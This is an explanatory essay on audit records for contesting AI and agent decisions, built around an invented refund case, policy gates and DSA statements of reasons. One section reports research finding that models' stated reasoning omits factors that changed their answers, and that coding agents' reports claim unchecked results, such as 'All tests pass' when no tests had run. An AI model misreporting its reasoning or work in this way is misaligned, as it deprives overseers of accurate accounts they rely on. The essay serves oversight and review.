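# Audit records for contesting AI decisions: contents, queries, integrity and use in governance

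## Who contests an AI decision, and what they need from the record

An audit record is a structured account of a single AI decision, which an organisation keeps so that people can review the decision later. Lenders, welfare offices, schools and shops use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, and some of those decisions are wrong. Somebody then has to work out what happened, often weeks later, from whatever information the system left behind.

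The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system, or the member of its staff who answers for the system's decisions. An affected person is someone the system makes a decision about, such as a loan applicant, who may also challenge that decision. The operator's policy is a set of rules, with a version number, that sets out which decisions or actions the operator allows. A constraint is a condition in the policy that a decision or action must meet.

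A person who contests a decision asks whether it was right and seeks its reversal if it was not. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) make this checkable by asking whether the particular decision followed the rules that applied to it. Their example is Lufthansa's pricing algorithm, which raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. When the German regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, investigated, Lufthansa first answered that the algorithm had acted autonomously, which the regulator considered irrelevant. Lufthansa was cleared by evidence that only the more expensive booking tiers were still available and that prices within each tier were comparable with earlier years. A description of how the algorithm calculates fares would not have established either fact. The reviewer needs to know when each tier sold out and what it cost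 over time, so Aler Tubella and colleagues ask operators to record the inputs, the relevant state of the world and, where the algorithm learns, the version that made the decision.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, for instance which debt to pay off before applying again. Someone who contests the refusal presumes that it may be a mistake and looks for evidence that would overturn it.

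### Who contests

Most writing on the subject focuses on the affected person. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a typical example, assumes a layperson who has received an unfavourable decision and wants to change it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found the same emphasis in 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. The submissions treated the ability to contest as protection for individuals against more powerful decision makers. Some wanted lawyers, government bodies and other groups to be able to contest on an individual's behalf, and one wanted to include people whom an algorithm might affect in the future.

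Submissions from the health sector suggested that clinicians might also contest the output of the systems they work with. Front-line staff like these are well placed to spot a mistake but not always to act on it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. The public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say. One participant in the study suggested that the register cannot convey the conditions of the job: caseworkers may be short of time, and they may have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality-assurance staff then check. Nobody measured the effect, but the extra work gives caseworkers an incentive to agree with the tool. The report would be much shorter if a caseworker could point to the input that was wrong.

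In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe what different people need from the records of AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving every step. Developers want the full history of what the agent did. Auditors want to know where data came from, which policy version applied and what permissions the agent had. An affected person may need only the action that involved her, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to correction. One technical history rarely serves all of these readers, so Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views that share a single action identifier.

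They also looked at how much of this the public can see. Of 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on systems of this kind, 37 clearly described monitoring or step-by-step histories. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was general design research with no running agent. The gap is wide, although the sample was hand-picked, one person coded it, and companies may well have complaint routes that they never wrote about.

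An audit record has to work for the operator before it can work for anyone else, because the operator can reverse the decision and change the policy. When a customer complains, a member of staff must find out what happened before anyone can answer, and if she can't, the customer can't either. Operators do have reasons to defend their own decisions, and Freiesleben and colleagues remark that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that someone could use against them. This is a good argument for legal rights and outside auditors, but it doesn't justify neglecting what the operator records, because outsiders depend on those records too. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, and adds that a good record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so.

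### Judgements on cases and rulings on actions

When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the AI system has made a judgement on a case. In Freiesleben and colleagues' account of such judgements, the bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It therefore estimates a probability of repayment, p̂, from the facts it has on file about her, x̃, and approves the loan if p̂(x̃) is greater than a threshold τ. The facts on file may differ from the true facts, x.

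They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the bank to reverse its decision. The file may contain errors that changed the result. Several equally well-supported models may disagree about the applicant. Or the bank may have overlooked another fact about her that would override the prediction. In each case, the applicant can accept the bank's principles and argue that the bank has not followed them.

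A ruling on an action starts with an AI agent. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model chooses what to do next and acts through tools, such as a web search or a file reader. A tool call names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order number and an amount for a refund. Before the call runs, a policy gate can check it. This software compares the proposed action with the policy and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

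*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) writes a simple gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function contains no language model, and the same inputs always produce the same answer. When several gates run in order, the first rejection ends the check and supplies the reason. The design in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* instead evaluates every rule and reports pass, fail or not applicable for each.

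Companies already sell gates of this kind. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that intercepts an agent's requests and checks each against the operator's policies before the agent can reach a tool. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is a refund tool that only a user called John may use to process refunds. The written requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the code permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500 that the requirement allows. A real customer could be denied a refund because of this discrepancy, and a record that said only "refused" would not help anyone find it.

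An operator who contests a gate's ruling can argue that an input was wrong, that the gate applied the wrong version of a rule or a faulty translation of it, or that the rule itself is bad. There is no probability to dispute, because a gate doesn't estimate one. Of the grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues list, wrong values on file applies most directly to a gate. The quality of the model's reasoning is a separate matter, since a gate can correctly refuse a refund that an agent had excellent reasons to propose. Tallam (2026) states in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that controls of this sort govern what an agent may do, not how the model behaves.

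### Refund case R-204

Case R-204 is an invented example. On 12 May a retailer's AI agent proposes a refund of €1,800. The policy gate checks the proposal against version 7 of the refund policy, which has three rules.

| Rule | Content | Facts on 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| F | No refund while a fraud flag is open | The fraud team cleared the flag on 10 May; the gate's stored copy still has it open |
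| A | Refunds above €500 need a manager's prior approval | The amount is €1,800 and no approval exists |
| T | No refund more than 60 days after delivery | Delivery was 20 days ago |

The gate blocks the refund because its stored copy of the fraud flag is open. The head of the refund desk, who is the operator in this case, contests the decision. The customer is the affected person.

In the notation above, the gate's copy of the flag is an x̃ that no longer matches x. Shi and DiFranzo, writing about service agents in shops and airlines, recommend checking a proposed action against authoritative data on price, policy, identity and inventory, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's summary. In R-204, the gate did consult data from outside the agent, but the data were out of date.

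### Explanation and justification

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) summarises Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explaining an algorithmic decision and justifying it. An explanation is descriptive. It gives the person who asks knowledge of how the system reached the decision, and refers only to the system itself. A justification gives a reason why the decision should stand, which is normative and has to appeal to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm.

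A loan refusal shows the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. "Your income is below the threshold" explains the refusal, but the applicant may fairly ask who chose the threshold and why. The bank begins to justify the refusal when it cites its credit policy and that policy's purpose of keeping borrowers out of debts they cannot afford. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale as well as the workings of the system. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts and report a similar split between descriptive and normative explainability.

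In R-204, the gate refused the refund because it read the flag as open and applied rule F. That explanation is true, but it does not justify the refusal, because rule F forbids refunds while a flag is open and this flag had been closed for two days. Rule A could have supported a refusal, since nobody had approved the refund, but that would have been a different refusal, on a ground the gate did not give.

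Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer that a justification must cite an external norm. They treat it as an attempt to win the recipient's reasoned agreement through argument. This suits a conversation with a disappointed customer but is harder to build into a record, because whoever writes the record cannot know who will read it or what will persuade them. Tajouri and colleagues also warn that an organisation can offer reasons people will accept in place of its real ones. For example, an employer might reject applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and say that it wants to support the local economy. Henin and Le Métayer's definition is more practical for an operator with a written policy, because the policy is the external norm and the record can name the rule and the version.

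Freiesleben and colleagues object that Henin and Le Métayer's own tool, Algocate, is hard to use in practice because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms behind a decision and a ranking of how strong each argument is. These are hard to provide for a bank's credit model, but a policy gate's rules are already in code, so much of the specification for rulings on actions exists before anyone complains.

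### What a log line leaves out

Suppose that the only thing the retailer kept from R-204 is one line in a log: "refund refused, 12 May".

Programmers write log lines mainly for other programmers. Tallam describes them as free or loosely structured text that a system emits wherever its code happens to include a logging statement, with no guarantee that the set is complete. An audit record follows a schema, which specifies the record's fields and what each may hold, so that people can search and compare decisions. It also identifies the policy clauses behind each decision, so that whoever wrote the policy can find the clause responsible for a disputed one.

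A trace is broader than an audit record because it links the records of all the steps that led to a decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists what it may connect: prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations from one agent to another. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats a trace as whatever an agent must keep about a task to account for it later, and acknowledges that there may be no provably correct choice of how much to include. In R-204, the audit record would describe the gate's ruling, while the trace would also include the agent's steps before the proposal and, ideally, the moment when the gate copied the flag.

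A refusal based on a fraud flag can need a fuller record than an ordinary event log, even when the gate that issued it applies fixed rules. Brandes holds that an event log is enough where nothing was unsettled, but on the same account a matter also counts as unsettled if the answer depends on a condition that may change, such as a fraud flag.

The head of the refund desk must contest the decision, find the constraint that failed, and revise the policy if it was at fault. Brandes asks that a reader be able to explain a decision, see the limits of what it establishes, challenge it, and re-derive it by applying the recorded rules to the recorded inputs and checking that the same outcome follows. Revising the policy goes beyond these requirements because it affects future refunds as well as this one.

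She can do none of this with the log line. She cannot contest the finding about the fraud flag, because the line contains no finding. She cannot re-derive the refusal, because she has neither the inputs nor the policy version. She has to guess which constraint failed, and a sensible guess is wrong. Delivery was 20 days ago, so she can rule out T. The amount is well over €500 and she knows that no manager approved it, so A seems to be the one that failed. She obtains the approval and the agent proposes the refund again. The gate still has its old copy of the flag, so it refuses again, and the log gains a second line just like the first.

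Raising the approval limit, which she may now be tempted to request, would loosen a rule that had nothing to do with the refusal. The stale flag would remain and could block the next customer whom the fraud team has cleared.

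## What the record of one decision must contain

An operator can decide what to record by working backwards from what a reader will later have to do with it. Brandes takes this approach and sets two conditions for calling a decision record sufficient. What it says about the decision must be true, and people must be able to explain, bound, re-derive and challenge the decision without consulting anything beyond the record and the material it refers to. Bounding a decision means working out what people may rely on it for, and for how long. If a decision includes a step of human judgement that nobody can repeat, a record that identifies the step is still sufficient, because the reader then knows where re-derivation has to stop.

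The requirement of truth also affects when the record should be written. In the United States, courts judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons it supplies afterwards. Brandes borrows this principle and expects the decision-maker to write the record when making the decision. An account written after a complaint arrives may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation.

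### Ten questions and the removal test

From the four uses Brandes derives ten questions that a record must answer.

| Question | Uses that need the answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert or propose, and who was it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
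| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | All four |
| What does the result not establish? | Bound |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat? | Re-derive |
| On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where? | Challenge |

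To justify each of the ten questions, we check whether the reader would lose one of the record's uses if the record answered only the other nine.

Suppose the record of R-204 omitted the version of the refund policy. By the time the head of the refund desk reviews the case, the retailer may have moved from version 7 to version 8. She couldn't re-derive the refusal, because she wouldn't know which text of rule F to apply.

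If the record omitted what the refusal does not establish, she could still work that out, but other people might read too much into the refusal. A colleague who finds "refused, fraud flag" on the customer's file may take it as a finding of fraud, but Rule F applies whether or not the suspicion behind the flag is right. Brandes gives similar cases from other fields, where people read "accepted" as "true" and "released" as "cleared for any use".

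The refusal also depends on the flag remaining open. The record must include this condition so that readers know the refusal lapses when the fraud team clears the customer. It must also include a route for challenges so that the customer knows where to send an objection.

The question about why the matter was unsettled is harder to defend. Brandes's advice that an event log is enough for settled matters is risky for a retailer. A refusal under rule T looks settled when the gate issues it, because anyone can count the days since delivery. But the customer may then reply that the parcel came a month later than the courier reported. Nobody can tell in advance which inputs people will dispute, so it is safer to record the inputs every time.

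The removal test shows that each answer is useful, but not that ten answers are enough, and Brandes doesn't claim to have proved that they are. No one has tested whether readers with such a record do better than readers with an ordinary one.

### What agents add

Several parties can stand behind one action by an AI agent. An employee may give a task to a planning agent, which passes part of it to a second agent, which calls a tool. Tallam therefore defines an evidence record for an action *a* with six parts:

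e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

Here Π is the full chain of delegation, D(a) is the decision, and C is the set of policy clauses that produced it. R records whether the systems that had to enforce the decision did so. The identifiers in χ link the record to those of earlier and later steps, and μ is a cryptographic seal that makes later changes to the record detectable.

The record needs the whole chain because Tallam allows an agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. If Kᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions at step i, the agent's effective permissions are the intersection K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. Suppose a manager who may refund up to €5,000 lets an agent refund up to €1,000. A record that named only the manager would make a €3,000 refund by that agent look authorised. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, warn that it can be impossible to reconstruct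 which actions took place under a particular delegation, even from ordinary traces that contain every call.

The record needs R because what happens can differ from what was decided. A gate may allow a refund that the payment system rejects, or refuse one that the agent then issues through another tool. Tallam collects a separate status from the controls on the network, identities, machines and data.

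Decisions can also be more complicated than yes or no. In Tallam's worked example, an agent fetches a quarterly report to draft a summary. The system restricts which documents the search may return. It then withdraws the agent's permission to write to outside destinations for the rest of the session and rewrites the tool call's arguments so that personal details arrive as stand-in codes. A log of outcomes would show only that the agent read a report. To review such a case, an operator needs the arguments both as the agent proposed them and as the system ran them.

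The six parts of the record include no separate place for the state of the session. Tallam's procedure decides from that state, the delegation chain, the action and the policy, and it gives the same decision whenever all four are the same. Without a record of the session state, nobody could re-derive a ruling that depended on it. The fraud flag in R-204 poses the same problem, because the gate reads it from outside the proposed action. Sharma and Shah come closer to what the refund desk needs by asking which retrieved material and stored memories influenced a decision, where they came from and how fresh they were.

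The record should also state which versions of the model and its instructions were used. In *Documentation*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to track each update to a model, so that they can explain how one version reached a decision and why another might have reached a different one. For a commercial language model, a product name is not enough, because the supplier can change the model sold under that name. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) deal with this by naming a dated version of the model in every call. They also publish their prompts word for word, since the format of a prompt can affect the output. Even with the same version and prompt, a model may give different answers, so organisations should not promise that the record will let someone reproduce the agent's proposal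 exactly.

The record must also cover the people involved. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want operators to record what staff were shown, what they entered by hand and what they did, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. Brandes keeps a model's output among the evidence and asks for a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. If a manager released the R-204 refund despite the gate, the operator should therefore record her name, her reason and the ruling she overrode. These details would go in a new record that refers to the old one, since Tallam does not allow anyone to edit a sealed record.

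A person reviewing one tool call needs little of this material at first. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a review screen show the tool, the operation, its target, any quantities and the destination. For R-204, these would be the refund tool, a payment, the order, €1,800 and the customer's account. The list does not include the model's own explanation for the refund.

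### Why stated reasoning is only an output

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents usually end a task with a report on what they did. An operator should store both as model output, like the answer. They are weak evidence of why the model acted, and sometimes of what it did, even though they look like the explanation a reviewer wants.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often a model's stated reasoning mentions something known to have changed its answer. Twelve models with public weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. A hint might say that a Stanford professor favoured that option, or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young took the hint to have influenced the model and checked whether the model's reasoning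 acknowledged it.

It did so in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not reliably better. Hints about an earlier answer were the least likely to appear, at 35.5%. By a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of final answers. An operator who keeps only the final answer may therefore lose most of what the model disclosed.

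The exact percentages are uncertain. Another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, nobody checked a sample by hand, and a second automatic method put the overall rate at 82.6%. Even at that rate, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint that had changed the answer in about one case in six. Young's result for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while earlier researchers had found 39%. One possible reason, which Young could not rule out, is that the provider had updated the model in the meantime. An operator who recorded only "DeepSeek-R1" would also be unable to rule out such an update.

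Models can also leave influential factors out of their reasoning when they work from ordinary case files, without planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for differences that changed the decision but were not given as a reason. In a loan test with 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

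A bank employee who read only one of those explanations would have no reason to doubt it. But if the bank has kept the full application and the model version, someone can remove the sentence about religion and run the application again to see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat stated reasoning as an output to monitor, without assuming that it reflects the computation inside the model.

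Agents' reports on their own work have a different weakness, which is that they omit most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the software's log of tool calls in thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and nobody wants a report that lists them all. Some reports also described results the agent had never checked, which is more worrying. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when the log showed that it had only searched the test files and had run no tests.

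A manual check of 99 report statements that simple text matching could not resolve found support in the log for 36. Because the sample was limited to those statements, the share doesn't carry over to reports in general. The further an agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more closely its report tended to resemble that plan. A reviewer who relies on the report is therefore most likely to be misled when something unplanned happened.

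### The record of R-204

A record of the refund ruling could look like this in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. The notes after the double slashes are for the reader, and a stored record would omit them.

```
{
  "record_id": "R-204",
  "decided_at":  "2026-05-12T10:14:07Z",
  "recorded_at": "2026-05-12T10:14:08Z",   // made with the ruling
  "proposal": {
    "delegation": ["head-of-refund-desk", "refund-agent"],
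    "model": "supplier-model-2026-03-02",  // dated version
    "prompt_version": "refund-31",
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "84417", "amount_eur": 1800 },
    "stated_reasoning": "text-5521"        // kept as an output
  },
  "unsettled_because": "The fraud flag can change.",
  "inputs": {
    "fraud_flag": {
      "value": "open",
      "source": "gate's stored copy",
      "last_read_from_fraud_system": "2026-05-09T02:00:00Z"
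    },
    "manager_approval": null,              // none exists
    "delivered_on": "2026-04-22"
  },
  "decided_by": "refund-gate",
  "rule": { "policy": "refund", "version": 7, "clause": "F" },
  "ruling": "refuse",
  "applies_to": "this proposal only",
  "carried_out": "refund tool not called",
  "does_not_establish": "that the customer committed fraud",
  "holds_while": "the fraud flag is open",
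  "re_derive": "Apply clause F to the recorded flag.",
  "not_repeatable": "the agent's decision to propose the refund",
  "challenge": "Refund desk: wrong input, version or rule",
  "override": null
}
```

The head of the refund desk can now see that the gate refused under clause F because its copy of the flag was open. She applies the clause to the recorded value and gets the same refusal, so the gate followed its rule. She then sees that the gate last read the flag from the fraud team's system on 9 May, the day before the fraud team cleared the customer. The gate had used a three-day-old copy that had been wrong for two days.

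This is quick because the entry gives the time of the last reading. With the value alone, she would know that the gate and the fraud team disagreed, but not why. The gate might have misread a current flag, or somebody might have reopened the flag for an hour on 12 May. The entry must also give the value that the gate used. If a program later replaced "open" with the correct value, the record would describe the customer accurately but misstate what the gate relied on, and the refusal would no longer follow from the recorded inputs.

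She can also see that no manager has approved the refund, so fixing the flag will not be enough. This would be even clearer if the gate stored a separate result for every rule.

### Records of the process around the decision

The R-204 record shows that the copy was stale but not why. If the retailer had set the gate to refresh its copy every night, the refresh failed three nights in a row. If it had chosen a weekly refresh to save money, the gate worked as intended, but the schedule was a poor choice. The intended schedule should be in the documents from the gate's installation.

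Cobbe and colleagues cover this wider set of documents. They call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps suitable records at every stage. Their model is English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than its merits. They divide the process into four stages.

| Stage | Examples of what to keep |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers |
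| Model building | Where the data came from, choices made in training, test results |
| Decision-making | Operating procedures, inputs and outputs, versions, what staff saw and did, what followed |
| Investigation | Audits and their findings, what the organisation disclosed and to whom |

At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to answer to whom, and keeps information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people owed an answer. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, partly because reviewers cannot find what matters in a huge archive. They add that an incomplete record can lead a reviewer to the wrong part of the process, as the single log line pointed the refund desk towards rule A.

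Their framework shows an organisation where to look for things worth keeping, and leaves the format of the records to later work. Brandes supplies a format for the record of one decision and insists that a reader should not have to assemble it from several archives. An operator needs both kinds of record, but the decision record is the better place to start because the reviewer can use it to work out which other documents to open. In R-204, she would go straight to the gate's refresh schedule and could ignore the language model tests.

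### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

A record can be good or bad in several ways, and Brandes separates four properties that people tend to run together.

- Conformance means that the record passes checks that a program can make without understanding the rule. In R-204, the fields are present and filled in, and the record is not dated before the ruling.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses. "Contact the responsible reviewer" would fill the challenge field and tell the customer nothing. Only a reader can judge this.
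- Fidelity means that what the record says about the decision is true: the gate did hold the flag as open and did apply clause F. No check on the record alone can establish this, so it takes outside evidence, such as a log that someone else keeps.
- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it records can be wrong. The R-204 record is useful because it preserves a bad reason for a refusal in enough detail for someone to find the fault.

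Brandes tested what conformance checks can detect, using a schema Brandes had written earlier and three invented records that fitted it: a disputed label in a dataset, the release of a photograph for an advertising campaign, and a change in a register of clinical trials. From these records Brandes made 164 variants with one defect each. A standard program validated each variant against the schema, and three further checks tested for missing specialist fields, empty answers and contradictions between fields.

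| Defect | Variants | Rejected by schema validation | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field required for that type of case deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| A relation between fields broken | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Brandes wrote the schema, the records, the checks and the defects, and designed the last three groups so that the schema would accept them. The result of 51 defects caught out of 164 is therefore not a general detection rate for schema validation. The perfect score in the final column is unsurprising, because each added check targets a kind of defect that Brandes had planted. A stricter schema would also catch many of the empty answers.

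Individual records that wrongly passed the checks are better evidence, since one is enough to show that a check can fail. The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Five example records supplied with the schema passed all four checks, yet they were so formulaic that a dispute over a label and a dispute over admitting a piece of software had identically worded routes for challenges.

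Two more records passed every check despite being wrong. In one, Brandes falsified the label decision by changing a dissenting vote to agreement and calling the result unanimous. A careful reader would have found nothing wrong with it, and only the annotation platform's own log could expose the lie. The other accurately recorded a mistaken decision. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after enrolment began, although the dates in the record showed that the trial had not yet started. A reader who applied the rule to those dates would notice the mistake. The problem in R-204 is harder to find than this one because its recorded inputs do support the refusal, so the reader has to compare one of them with the fraud team's system.

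### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires something close to a decision record from online platforms. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting provider that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to seek redress. Since February 2024, the duty has applied to online platforms of every size (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023).

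Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the EU set up in September 2023. The European Commission's *API and Schema* specifies the fields. A platform must describe the facts in up to 5,000 characters and has up to 2,000 more to explain why the content was illegal or broke its terms. In other fields, the platform chooses from fixed options, for example to indicate whether the decision was fully or partly automated.

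Brandes checked this schema, which others had designed for another purpose, against the ten questions. Its fields fully cover four: who decided, on what material, under which rule, and with what result. They partly cover two more: they identify the content but don't separate allegations from the platform's findings, and the only limit they can express is whether content that broke the platform's terms was also illegal. The schema has no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, and how to challenge it.

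The public copy doesn't say how to challenge the decision. This gap is limited because Article 17 requires that information in the statement sent to the user. A researcher with the public copy can count removals but can't see whether the people affected had a workable way to object.

A schema shows only what platforms could write, so Brandes also read 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, even though the schema has a field for that. The better statements were quite short. One said that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use, which gives the developer something specific to fix or dispute. Only two statements had free text that mentioned any of the four questions the schema leaves out. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, and the other told a host how to return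 to short-term lets by updating a registration.

Some fields were filled in without giving the required information. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts, which would pass a check for blank fields. Another stated that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the form would go through.

The sample was very small. It had only 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day, while the database listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human grader. The grades also depended on how specific an explanation had to be. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through, 24 statements rather than 18 failed to explain why the item fell under the rule. Brandes did not see the statements that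 users received, and some platforms may tell their users more than they tell the database.

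## How a record shows which constraint failed

The record of R-204 gives clause F as the reason for the refusal and has no results for the other two rules. The head of the refund desk noticed the missing approval only because she read the inputs herself. She could easily miss it in a policy with thirty rules, so a record should also show each rule's result and how the gate combined the results.

### From inputs to a ruling

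A policy gate collects its inputs, some from the proposed action and some from other systems. It tests each rule against them and combines the results into a ruling. If we write the three refund rules as constraints that a refund has to meet, version 7 of the policy becomes:

allow = (fraud flag closed) and (amount ≤ €500 or manager approved) and (delivered ≤ 60 days ago)

A gate that evaluated all of this on 12 May would get these results:

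| Rule | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F | The stored copy of the flag is open | Violated |
| A | The amount is €1,800 and no approval exists | Violated |
| T | Delivery was 20 days ago | Met |

Because "and" joins the three constraints, a single violation is enough for a refusal, and this refund has two.

A gate that stops at the first failure never evaluates rule A, so it reports only F. The head of the refund desk gets the flag corrected, the agent proposes the refund again, and the gate now refuses it under A. Both reports are accurate, but the customer waits through a second refusal that the desk could have foreseen on 12 May. Stopping early saves work, especially when a rule needs data from a slow system. However, the gate could refuse the refund immediately and then evaluate the remaining rules for the record.

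How an operator writes its rules also affects what the record can show. Cedar, the policy language in AWS's refund example, has "permit" and "forbid" policies. Cedar evaluates them all and allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. When forbid policies cause a refusal, Cedar returns a list of the ones that matched. If the retailer wrote F, A and T as separate forbid policies, the list for R-204 would contain both F and A. If it put all three conditions into a single permit policy, the refund would match no policy, so Cedar would refuse it by default and return an empty list. The customer is refused either way, but the empty list doesn't show the refund desk which conditions failed.

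### Met, violated or undecidable

Records often lack some of the inputs, so a constraint needs a third possible result, undecidable, for when the surviving records can neither confirm nor refute it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) defines "and" and "or" for logs in which each basic fact is true, false or unknown. These definitions give the following table for constraints with two parts, whose order makes no difference.

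| One part | Other part | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Met | Violated | Violated | Met |
| Met | Undecidable | Undecidable | Met |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Undecidable | Violated | Undecidable |
| Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Suppose the records don't show whether a manager approved a refund. A refund of €300 still meets rule A because it is below the limit, but for a refund of €1,800, rule A is undecidable. Even then, the refusal in R-204 would follow from the recorded inputs, because the gate's copy of the flag was open and an "and" condition fails if any part of it is violated.

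A record therefore has to distinguish between "nobody approved this" and "nobody recorded whether anyone approved this". R-204 violates rule A if nobody approved it, but if nobody recorded whether anyone did, there is no way to tell whether it violates the rule. The R-204 record lists the approval as "null", which could mean either, so the schema should specify that "null" means no approval exists.

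The table labels slightly too many conditions undecidable. For example, if the amount is missing, it labels "the amount is at most €500 or it is more than €500" undecidable, although this is true of any amount. A reviewer can catch such cases by trying the possible values of the missing input.

The operator must also decide what the gate should do when it cannot evaluate a rule. The cautious choices are to refuse the action or refer it to a person. Cedar instead skips any policy that produces an error. If rule F were a forbid policy and a missing flag caused an error, a refund that met the other rules could go through without any fraud check. Cedar lists the policy that produced the error in its diagnostics, so an operator should store those with the decision.

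### The smallest changes that would allow the refund

If the record gives a result for every rule, a reviewer can work out which minimal sets of changes would get the refund through the gate. A set is minimal if every change in it is necessary.

Where "and" joins several constraints, every violated one needs a repair. Where "or" joins alternatives, one repair is enough. Rule F has a single repair, which is to clear the flag in the gate's copy. Rule A has two, because the desk can obtain approval or reduce the amount. R-204 therefore has two minimal sets:

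- clear the flag and obtain a manager's approval;
- clear the flag and cut the amount to €500.

Clearing the flag alone leads to the second refusal. Making all three changes would work, but one would be unnecessary. The two sets have the same number of changes, but the customer will not see them as equal, since a cut to €500 leaves her €1,300 worse off. The record should show both sets so that people can choose between them.

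Five violated constraints with two repairs each would give 2⁵ = 32 sets of repairs, so a review screen should drop those that nobody can carry out. Sometimes this leaves none. If the parcel had arrived 61 days earlier, for example, correcting the flag or approval would not help, and the desk would have to dispute the delivery date or ask for an exception.

A minimal set shows what the gate would accept, which is not always what staff should do. For example, a manager who approves R-204 without looking at the case, only to get it past the gate, satisfies rule A but defeats its purpose.

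### Wrong input, wrong rule or correct refusal

A violated constraint may be a mistake or exactly what the operator intended. Three comparisons help a reviewer to tell which.

| Compare | With | A difference means |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded result | The result of applying the recorded rule to the recorded inputs | The gate malfunctioned |
| The recorded inputs | Their original sources, as they stood at the time of the ruling | An input was wrong |
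| The rule in the gate's code | The written policy then in force | The rule was wrong |

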